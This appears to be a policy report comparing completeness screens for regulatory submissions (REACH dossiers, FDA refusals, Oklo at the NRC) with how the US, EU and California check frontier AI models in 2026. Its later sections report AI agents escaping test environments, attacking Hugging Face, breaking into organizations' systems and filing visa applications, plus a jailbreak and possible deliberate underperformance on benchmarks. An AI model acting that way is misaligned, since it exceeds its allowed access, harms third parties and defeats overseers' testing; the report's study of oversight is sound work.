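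In many of the undecided dossiers, the company had used data from a similar substance or given a reason for leaving a study out, and the checkers could not tell from a brief look whether this was justified. The FDA's 510(k) checklist leaves such questions to the substantive review, but under REACH most dossiers may never get one. At the time of the German research, ECHA had to check only 5% of dossiers for compliance. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, cited this figure when it called for ECHA to have more resources. In 2020, the European Commission raised the minimum to 20% through Regulation (EU) 2020/507.

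The finding of one compliant dossier sounds worse than the figures for individual endpoints because a dossier has to pass on every endpoint, so even moderate failure rates leave very few dossiers compliant. Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020), which covers a later part of the research, reports that on average 45% of the entries for an endpoint were compliant, 24% were not, and 31% were too complex to decide within the project. The non-compliant share ranged from 9% to 46% depending on the endpoint. If each of seven endpoints independently had a 45% chance of passing, only about 4 dossiers in 1,000 would pass on all seven. This is only an illustration, because faults in one dossier are probably related.

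ECHA's own checks had similar results. By the end of 2013, it had completed compliance checks on more than 1,000 dossiers and found 69% non-compliant in at least one respect, according to an abstract by its director of evaluation in *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*, a workshop volume from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). ECHA had not chosen most of these dossiers at random, so the rate among all dossiers may have been lower.

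REACH's completeness check therefore accepted too many dossiers for acceptance to be a sign that the safety information was adequate, even if the staff and software running it made no mistakes. The German project also suggests that screening the evidence would have been feasible, at roughly 13 dossiers per calendar day, though a screen of that depth would have left a large share undecided.

### What the FDA's refusals of drug applications reveal

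The best statistics on refusals come from a study of the FDA's refuse-to-file letters by the agency's own staff, which Harinder Singh Chahal and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in February 2021. It covers 103 letters issued between 2008 and 2017, according to *FDA Refuse-To-File Decisions Are Rare* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The letters concerned 98 applications, 73 for new drugs and 25 for supplements seeking to add claims about a drug's effectiveness. Endpoints News' *Biopharma execs routinely shun revealing the hard truth* puts the total number of applications at 2,475, so the FDA refused about 4%.

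The researchers counted 644 reasons for refusal, about six per letter. The most common was missing information needed to assess the drug's quality, safety or efficacy, according to BioCentury's *Study could revive pressure for FDA to release refuse-to-file, complete response letters* (2021). This suggests that the FDA was not refusing applications mainly over formatting or missing signatures. Frequent reasons included problems with chemistry and manufacturing information and applicants ignoring the agency's earlier advice.

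Pink Sheet reports that a refusal could add a year and a half to a drug's approval time. The 103 letters covered 98 applications, so at most five applications were refused more than once. That could mean companies usually fixed the problems, but some may have given up.

Outsiders have little chance to judge the refusals. Companies disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters, and those disclosures matched only 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal. The FDA generally can't publish the letters, so the main evidence that it refused applications for good reasons is its own staff's reading of the letters.

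The study does not suggest that the FDA refused too many applications, but its design could not have revealed this. To estimate wrongful refusals, researchers would need to know what happened when the FDA reviewed applications it had wanted to refuse. Applicants can bring about such reviews by filing over protest, and approval of a protested application without major changes would suggest that the refusal had been wrong. To estimate wrongful acceptances, researchers would need to search the accepted 96% of applications for gaps that staff should have noticed. A 4% refusal rate could result from a good screen, a lax one or careful applicants.

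### When a screen saves staff time

None of these cases gives a full account of the hours that screening took and saved. But we can still work out what would have to be true for a screen to save time.

Let *s* be the staff time needed to screen one submission, *p* the share of submissions that are deficient, *d* the share of deficient submissions that the screen catches, and *w* the work that staff would otherwise waste on each deficient submission. Staff spend *s* on every submission, good or bad. They save *w* only when a submission is deficient and the screen catches it, which happens in a share *p × d* of all cases. On average, then, they save *p × d × w* per submission, and the screen saves time only if

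*s < p × d × w*

In this invented example, a regulator spends 4 staff-days screening each submission. The screen catches 80% of deficient submissions, and each one caught saves 40 staff-days of wasted review. If 30% of submissions are deficient, screening saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = 9.6 staff-days per submission, well above the 4 it takes. If only 10% are deficient, it saves 3.2 staff-days, which is less than it takes. The screen breaks even when 12.5% of submissions are deficient.

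| Per 100 submissions (invented numbers) | 30% deficient | 10% deficient |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient submissions | 30 | 10 |
| Caught by the screen | 24 | 8 |
| Staff-days saved | 960 | 320 |
| Staff-days spent on screening | 400 | 400 |
| Net effect, in staff-days | +560 | −80 |

Resubmissions reduce the gain a little. If all 24 companies in the first column fix their submissions and return, staff spend another 96 days on screening.

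Each case above corresponds to a different part of this condition. The FDA could refuse millions of e-cigarette applications over a missing assessment with very little work per product, so even a small saving on each would have been worthwhile. Under REACH, the completeness check may also have taken little work, but *d* was close to zero for a test on the wrong material. With Oklo, staff detected the gaps, but the NRC accepted the application anyway, so it did not save the work of reviewing it. It had estimated the first step of the review at 2,500 staff hours, or about 312 eight-hour days. Not all of that would count toward *w*, since staff would have needed to learn about the reactor's safety argument anyway.

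If every FDA refusal was correct, the agency's 4% refusal rate for drugs means *p × d* was 0.04, so the screen saved time only if each refusal spared staff at least 25 times the work of a single screen. That is plausible for a drug application, which many specialists review over several months, but would be much less plausible for a product that one person can review in a week.

A low refusal rate can also be misleading because a screen may deter deficient submissions. Suppose that in the invented example 30% of submissions would be deficient without a screen, but only 10% are once companies know that staff will check. Without the screen, staff waste an average of 12 days per submission (0.3 × 40). With it, they spend 4 days screening each submission and waste an average of 0.8 days on deficient ones that slip through (0.1 × 0.2 × 40). The screen saves 7.2 days per submission, but it would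 appear to lose time if we counted only the work saved on the submissions it catches.

Wrongful refusals add a further cost. If the screen wrongly refuses a share *f* of sound submissions, and each such refusal costs *c*, the condition becomes

*s + (1 − p) × f × c < p × d × w*

If 30% of submissions are deficient and 5% of sound ones are wrongly refused, the screen is worthwhile as long as each wrongful refusal does less harm than losing 160 staff-days. At 20 staff-days of harm per wrongful refusal, the screen's total burden is an average of 4.7 staff-days per submission, against a saving of 9.6. At 200, the burden rises to 11 and exceeds the saving.

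The result depends heavily on whose costs *c* includes. A regulator counting only its own time would include a meeting with the company and a second screen. The applicant would add the income and staff time it lost while waiting, which could easily exceed 160 days of one person's work. Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the product, though it may spare others harm if the product is dangerous. Wrongful acceptances need no separate term as long as the substantive review catches what the screen missed. But if acceptance is in practice the last check, as it is for most chemical dossiers, wrongful acceptances can be the largest cost.

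### Few applicants with large budgets

Saving time is a weaker reason to screen submissions for frontier AI than for e-cigarettes, because only a few developers build such models and they can afford to pay people to assemble complete submissions. With the invented numbers above, a reviewer that received ten submissions a year would save 56 staff-days a year by screening if 30% were deficient, but lose 8 if 10% were. The reviewer would also have to write the checklist, train staff and handle disputes before saving anything. If this took 200 staff-days, the reviewer would need between three and four years to recover that time, even in the more favorable case. With so few developers, staff could just telephone one when a document was missing.

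With a much longer review, a deficient submission might waste 400 staff-days instead of 40, and the screen would then save at least as much staff time as it used even if only 10% of submissions were deficient. But reviewers can often ask for a missing item and continue with other parts of the file, so wasted work doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the review. It grows most when the missing item determines what else staff have to examine, as Oklo's accident analysis did.

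A screen may still be worthwhile because it leaves a clear record. The NRC could list in its denial letter what it had asked Oklo for, when it had asked, and how Oklo had responded. Without such a record, a regulator would find it harder to defend a refusal in court, and outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the regulator or the applicant had caused a delay. Keeping a record takes little work and doesn't require the power to refuse anything, so a reviewer who tests models by voluntary agreement could keep one too.

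The other possible benefit is a firm evidence standard. When a field has few applicants, each one matters a great deal to the regulator and perhaps to the government, so the regulator may be tempted to accept a weak submission and hope the missing evidence will follow. The NRC used the flexibility in its procedures to accept Oklo's application with known gaps. A rule requiring staff to return any submission that lacked specified evidence would have made that harder. It would also have kept Oklo out of the review when neither side could say precisely what such an application should contain, so the value of a firm standard depends on how well the regulator understands the product.

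The FDA's experience with e-cigarettes suggests how to reduce that risk. In July 2021 the agency named two study designs, and within weeks it had to accept others. Its August wording described what a study had to establish and left companies some choice of method. This suits a field whose test methods are still changing, but it requires more judgment from the screener, which raises *s* and probably the number of disputes. Publishing the standard before the deadline also matters, because a company that learns after submitting that it needed a different study can't use that information until its next submission. This is true even if American courts allow a regulator to develop its standard case by case, as they may.

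## What does the United States government check before a frontier model is released?

The US government examines some frontier models before release under two voluntary arrangements. One is a set of testing agreements between AI developers and a small center in the Commerce Department. The other is a framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 and the White House has shown only to selected companies. Neither formally requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. But that summer Anthropic shut down two models after the government restricted them, and OpenAI held back a launch at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right now describe the system as licensing in practice.

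### What the June order provides for

The framework is based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order the White House issued on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, and CISA helps defend civilian government networks.

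The agencies first had to develop "a classified benchmarking process", in effect a set of standard tests with secret contents, to assess how capable AI models are at advanced cyber work. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but the phrase could refer to the threshold, the designation of each model, or both.

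The term "covered frontier model" is therefore narrower than "frontier model" in the usual sense, because only cyber abilities count. A model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The developer in the invented example sent a cyber report but forgot the biological one, which is outside the scope of section 3.

The agencies' other task was to design the voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public release may be later still. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered a week would still comply with the text. The developer and the government choose the partners together, partly so that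 early access can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under its final clause, section 3 of the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause limits how officials can interpret section 3, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable right against the government. A drug company can insist that the FDA file its application over protest, but a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model gets no comparable right from this order.

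The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that CISA is equipped to do its part of the work. The administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

### The testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before deployment and related research. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has also renegotiated the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have had since August 2024 to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

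CAISI will test the models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* relays NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations completed by May and adds that developers may supply models with reduced safeguards. A tester who has only the finished product may see repeated refusals and learn little about what the model can do without its safeguards. The tester needs both versions to measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, so a screener would have to check that both had arrived.

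CAISI used to publish reports on how certain AI systems performed. On 26 June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. It had stopped by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación. The center also had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

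The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

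The center still publishes guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for responding when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) get around their operators' controls during training or testing. But outsiders can't learn from such guidance how a given model did in its tests. They also can't learn from a total of 40 evaluations how often CAISI received a package it couldn't use, or whether any developer changed a model because of what the testers found. The FDA's staff at least published the number of drug applications they had refused and the reasons.

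### The summer of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, treats the announcement as the start of the process that led to the June order.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to another Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls are usually used to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad, but these barred foreign nationals from using the models even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so complicated to enforce that it shut the models down, according to *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

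The case against Fable involved a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) that another private organization claimed to have found. Anthropic claimed it had already tested the model with government officials, who assured it that the model was safe. Londoño writes that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation.

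Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch and had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

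Fable was back by 17 July, after weeks offline and private talks between Anthropic and the White House. New guardrails limited its abilities and switched users to weaker models more often.

Both cases happened before the agencies had finished the framework, so they may be a poor guide to how the government will act once it has a settled procedure.

### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

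In late July, companies still didn't know how the review would work, which models it would cover or whether it would really be voluntary, according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the administration also hadn't disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would begin using the framework.

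White House staff went over the document with industry on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with companies in the process. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that other companies, researchers and US allies therefore won't know what it contains.

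In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. That may matter less if the review doesn't cover those companies. According to a column in Semafor, people familiar with the matter told Politico that the review would cover only top-tier models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones. But a small company that hopes to build a top-tier model would still want to know what it will have to provide.

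Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The group also wants the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government answered with 132 pages and blacked out nearly all of the substance. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents anyway. As far as news reports show, the framework was still unpublished in early December 2026.

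The administration did tighten one rule in the meantime. On 9 October, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that AI companies would have to report security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department processed none of them. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, officials called the reporting duty a national security obligation, but their statement included no penalties for ignoring it. The duty applies after an incident, so it adds nothing to what a developer must show before release.

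### What a developer has to send

Section 3 of the June order provides for access to a model but does not specify any test report, safety case, system card or version record that must come with it. One likely reason is that the government plans to run its own tests. An agency with its own benchmarks can learn a good deal from the model alone, whereas the FDA depends on the company's studies and cannot proceed when one is missing.

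Testers would still need a version record that covers the harness and safeguards, and the unpublished framework may well require one. The table separates what the order settles from what outsiders can't find out.

| Question | Text of the June order | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| What must the developer send? | Access to the model; no list of documents | Whether the framework contains a list, and what happens if an item is missing |
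| When does the period start? | Up to 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners | Whether it can start before the testers have everything they need |
| When does it end? | At the planned release to partners | Whether the government can ask for longer |
| What does the government decide? | Whether the model is "covered" | Whether anyone also decides if it may be released |
| What can the developer do if it disagrees? | Nothing enforceable under the order | Whether there is an informal appeal |

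As the second and third rows show, the June order counts this period backward from a date the developer chooses, whereas the FDA's review clock runs forward from a complete submission.

Suppose a developer plans to release its model to trusted partners on 1 October and gives the government access on 1 September. The testers can't run the hacking tests without the developer's harness, which arrives on 20 September. If the FDA's device rule applied, a 30-day period would start on 20 September and end on 20 October. Under the order's text, the testers have 11 days left. The developer could agree to wait, but the order doesn't require it to, so an incomplete package reduces the government's testing time. Under a completeness screen, it would delay the applicant instead.

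An outsider also couldn't tell who was to blame for a delay. If a developer postponed a launch by a month, it might have submitted too little information, the testers might have been slow, or officials might have raised a new objection. The NRC's letter to Oklo showed what the agency had asked for and when. Nothing similar is public for GPT-5.6, so the 12 days of its limited preview could have been spent on testing, negotiation or waiting for a signature.

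The published material is even less helpful on what evidence would count. HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a fuller copy of the Associated Press story, includes an example from Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents. A tester who asks an agent to book a flight and checks only that the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake made along the way. An evidence screen could reject results without a record of the agent's steps. But Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, so a regulator that required one particular kind of record could repeat the FDA's mistake with its first e-cigarette memo.

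### Voluntary testing or licensing?

The administration presents its approach as collaboration. The June order attributes AI's growth to removing "bureaucratic constraints" and promises close work with industry on security. In October, Scott Kupor, vice chair of a new White House task force on AI, argued that developers bear much of the responsibility for vetting their products and that slowing down would not stop adversaries. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he also said the task force was considering how the government could independently check companies' safety claims. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House in September, which includes outside audits, follows the same collaborative approach.

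There are reasonable grounds for keeping part of the process secret. If the cyber benchmarks draw on real software weaknesses, publishing them would help attackers. Developers could also train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions they had seen. The Semafor column, which is one journalist's opinion, argues that the framework's main use is to give the government a head start on new abilities, which could be valuable for both attack and defense and is worth keeping private. Nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the columnist sees little of substance to hide.

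These arguments justify keeping the tests secret much better than they justify keeping the procedure secret. A hostile government would learn almost nothing about how well a model can hack from a list of required documents, a time limit or a route of appeal. The FDA publishes its checklists but keeps companies' confidential data private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI to banking, where people outside the banks need to know how regulators define a violation. If, as the columnist argues, the government can't yet tell whether a model is safe, developers and the public have more reason to ask on what basis it held GPT-5.6 back.

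The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The export controls on Anthropic served as a warning to every other developer, and OpenAI then limited its launch when the government asked. The center concedes that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it is worried that one administration holds this power in secret while also fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter. In its hypothetical example, officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

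Londoño reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He also dislikes FDA-style approval, but considers it better than the current arrangement. An agency acting under a law passed by Congress has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

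Both critics claim somewhat more than their evidence supports. The Center for American Progress calls the government's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order's clause on licensing, but that clause means only that section 3 does not create a licensing power, and the Commerce Department used export controls, which are a different power. Londoño concludes that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. Yet Anthropic, by its own account, had tested Fable with the government and received assurances, so cooperation seems to offer little protection. It is plausible that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI's statement mentions only a request.

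The order, unlike approval regulation, lets developers proceed without an answer from the government. But OpenAI waited for an answer in June and July, and Anthropic couldn't offer Fable again until the government lifted its controls. Two cases in one summer, both from before the framework existed, are too few to establish a settled licensing system, but they show that a leading developer would take a considerable risk by ignoring a request to wait.

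The effect of any completeness rule in the framework depends on whether participation is really voluntary. If it is, a developer that finds the rule unreasonable can leave and release its model anyway. If the developer needs the government's approval, the rule could keep the model off the market, and only the people involved would know why.

### Bills in Congress

Both critics want Congress to act. The Center for American Progress calls for a law that would set clear requirements for frontier models and let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule him. Around the August recess, it named the recently introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at some of this. In July, Londoño pointed to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as an alternative that Congress was already considering.

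Neither piece describes what these bills would require a developer to submit before release, so the bills' names alone are no evidence that Congress is planning a completeness screen. Such a screen would need one provision listing the required items and another specifying how a missing item affects the release date. A bill could create a strong power to halt a dangerous model without including either provision.

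## Which laws require documents about a frontier model, and does anyone check that they are complete?

The US federal government has not published a list of what a developer must submit, but the European Union, California and China have public rules. In the EU and California, a developer can release its model before an official checks the documents. Chinese officials examine the documents before a service opens to the public, but they look mostly for forbidden content and much less for dangerous abilities.

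### The first Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that sign it commit to giving a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

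According to the text of the Code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it, and which versions it will offer, including how their risks and safeguards differ;
- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed;
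- all relevant test results, how the testers obtained and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and security measures, with the limitations of the safeguards, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
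- information on whether the model changes the wider risks, for example because of a new training technique.

This list would expose both gaps in the invented submission. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of biological weapons, so a report with nothing on them would be visibly incomplete. The company must also describe its versions and compare their scores, so a reader would have a good chance of noticing that the cyber tests were run on an older version. But the Code, like the FDA's device checklist, sometimes allows an explanation in place of evidence, as with the outside evaluators.

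A signatory must finish its risk assessment before placing the model on the market, and give the AI Office access to the report by the time it does so. The signatory can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report needs only the reasons for proceeding and the information on wider risks.

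Suppose a company releases a model on Monday 2 November 2026. Its full report could arrive as late as 23 November, ignoring public holidays. For three weeks, the AI Office might have the company's argument that the model is acceptably safe but not the test results, the description of the versions or the outside evaluators' reports. Its staff could not run an evidence screen until those arrived.

Submitting a Model Report is therefore not a request for approval. The Code has no stage at which the AI Office accepts or refuses the report, sets no deadline for its review, and does not require the company to wait for an answer. The Code does use the term "confirmed" report, but its glossary defines this as one that has received the approvals required by "the applicable governance procedures", which appears to mean the company's own. If the Office does not respond, its silence does not count even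 as a finding that the report was complete.

Companies send their reports through an online platform called EU SEND. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the platform as keeping information confidential, intact and authentic. A report could have all three qualities and still be incomplete. Companies that haven't signed the Code must use the same platform to explain how they intend to comply with the Act by other means.

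Some checking may still happen informally. The Commission expects companies to collaborate with the AI Office's technical staff, who could point out a missing test before release, though outsiders can't tell how often they do.

The AI Office probably has enough people to check for missing items. The experts who led the drafting of this part of the Code assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, or about four per company if there are ten. Judging the evidence is a much larger job, and the same experts wanted 100 people in the safety unit.

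### What the Commission can demand

The companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2026 to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require companies to correct problems, and fine them.

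Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission request the documents a company has to keep under the Act, and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The company remains fully responsible for the answer even if its lawyers supply it.

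Under this procedure, if the company in the invented example left out its biological tests, the Commission could request the missing report by name, set a deadline, and fine the company if it sent only part of it. But an official would first have to notice the gap and decide to ask, and the model could stay on the market in the meantime.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, according to a law firm's note republished on Mondaq. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

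It is less clear how early these powers apply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official has said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market. Some legal experts argue that the Act doesn't cover models in testing at all. Either way, these powers do not amount to routine inspection of each model before release.

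### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the Office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had made its first requests that week, so the date of 29 August in the note on Mondaq can't be right. The note may have taken its date from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

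In its requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protected the models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It also asked companies, including some that had not published a summary of their training data, how they complied with copyright law.

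News reports differ slightly on how many companies received requests. Euractiv reports that more than 30 received the copyright requests alone, whereas Borak (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, and Boursorama give more than 30 as the total for all requests. The Commission has not named the recipients.

The safety questions overlap heavily with the Model Report, which should already describe a company's security measures and the access it gave outside evaluators. The overlap has several possible explanations. Some recipients may not have owed a report yet, because they hadn't signed the Code or their models were too old. Others may have sent a report that lacked detail, or the Office may have wanted to verify the reports it had received.

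Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. This second-hand account doesn't specify which documents these were or what the Office thought was missing. It dates from October, when Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. She listed the same subjects as in August, so she was probably describing the same requests.

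By then the Commission had a more urgent reason to ask. In July, an OpenAI agent had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic had revealed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies answered the first requests, and that on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. On 9 November the office was still analyzing the first answers.

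Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. A completeness screen would not have solved this, because a set of incident reports can look complete even when an incident was never reported. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

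The Commission could still open a formal investigation. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the questions to the two companies as the main enforcement news. As far as news reports show, no company had been fined over its safety documents by then.

### California's transparency reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A large frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

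Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new model. The statute allows the developer to publish the report at the moment of release, so nobody outside the company need see it earlier, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as due before release. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the report gives facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can include all this in a system card.

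Anyone could check such a report against the statute's list in a few minutes. Screening the evidence would be much harder, because the law requires only summaries. A large developer could write one paragraph on its biological tests without stating which version of the model it tested, and a reader would have no raw results to check it against.

Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. They send the California Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers report serious safety incidents to the same office. But the only requirement for the transparency report is that developers publish it, so no official has to confirm that it is complete.

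A large developer that fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

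Critics say nobody systematically checks whether the documents are complete. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 includes no power to prohibit a release, no requirement for an independent audit and no dedicated regulator. It adds that California's political process had rejected stronger provisions.

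*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favorable. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves it to them to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. If legislators had set detailed requirements early, they might have locked in bad ones, as the FDA nearly did with its first e-cigarette memo.

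The Carnegie study and ARI disagree less than it may seem, because an attorney general who can investigate a suspicious report has some power to verify it, but nobody has a duty to check each report as it appears. The Carnegie study also finds that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. It leaves several basic choices open, including how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incoming incident information. Staff couldn't screen the frameworks for completeness until someone had specified how much detail they must contain.

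One contributor to the study has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. Their range of experience is useful, but these ties are also a reason for some caution.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the people who audit AI companies. One will require auditors to register with the state, and the other creates a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers. Neither law requires a developer to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

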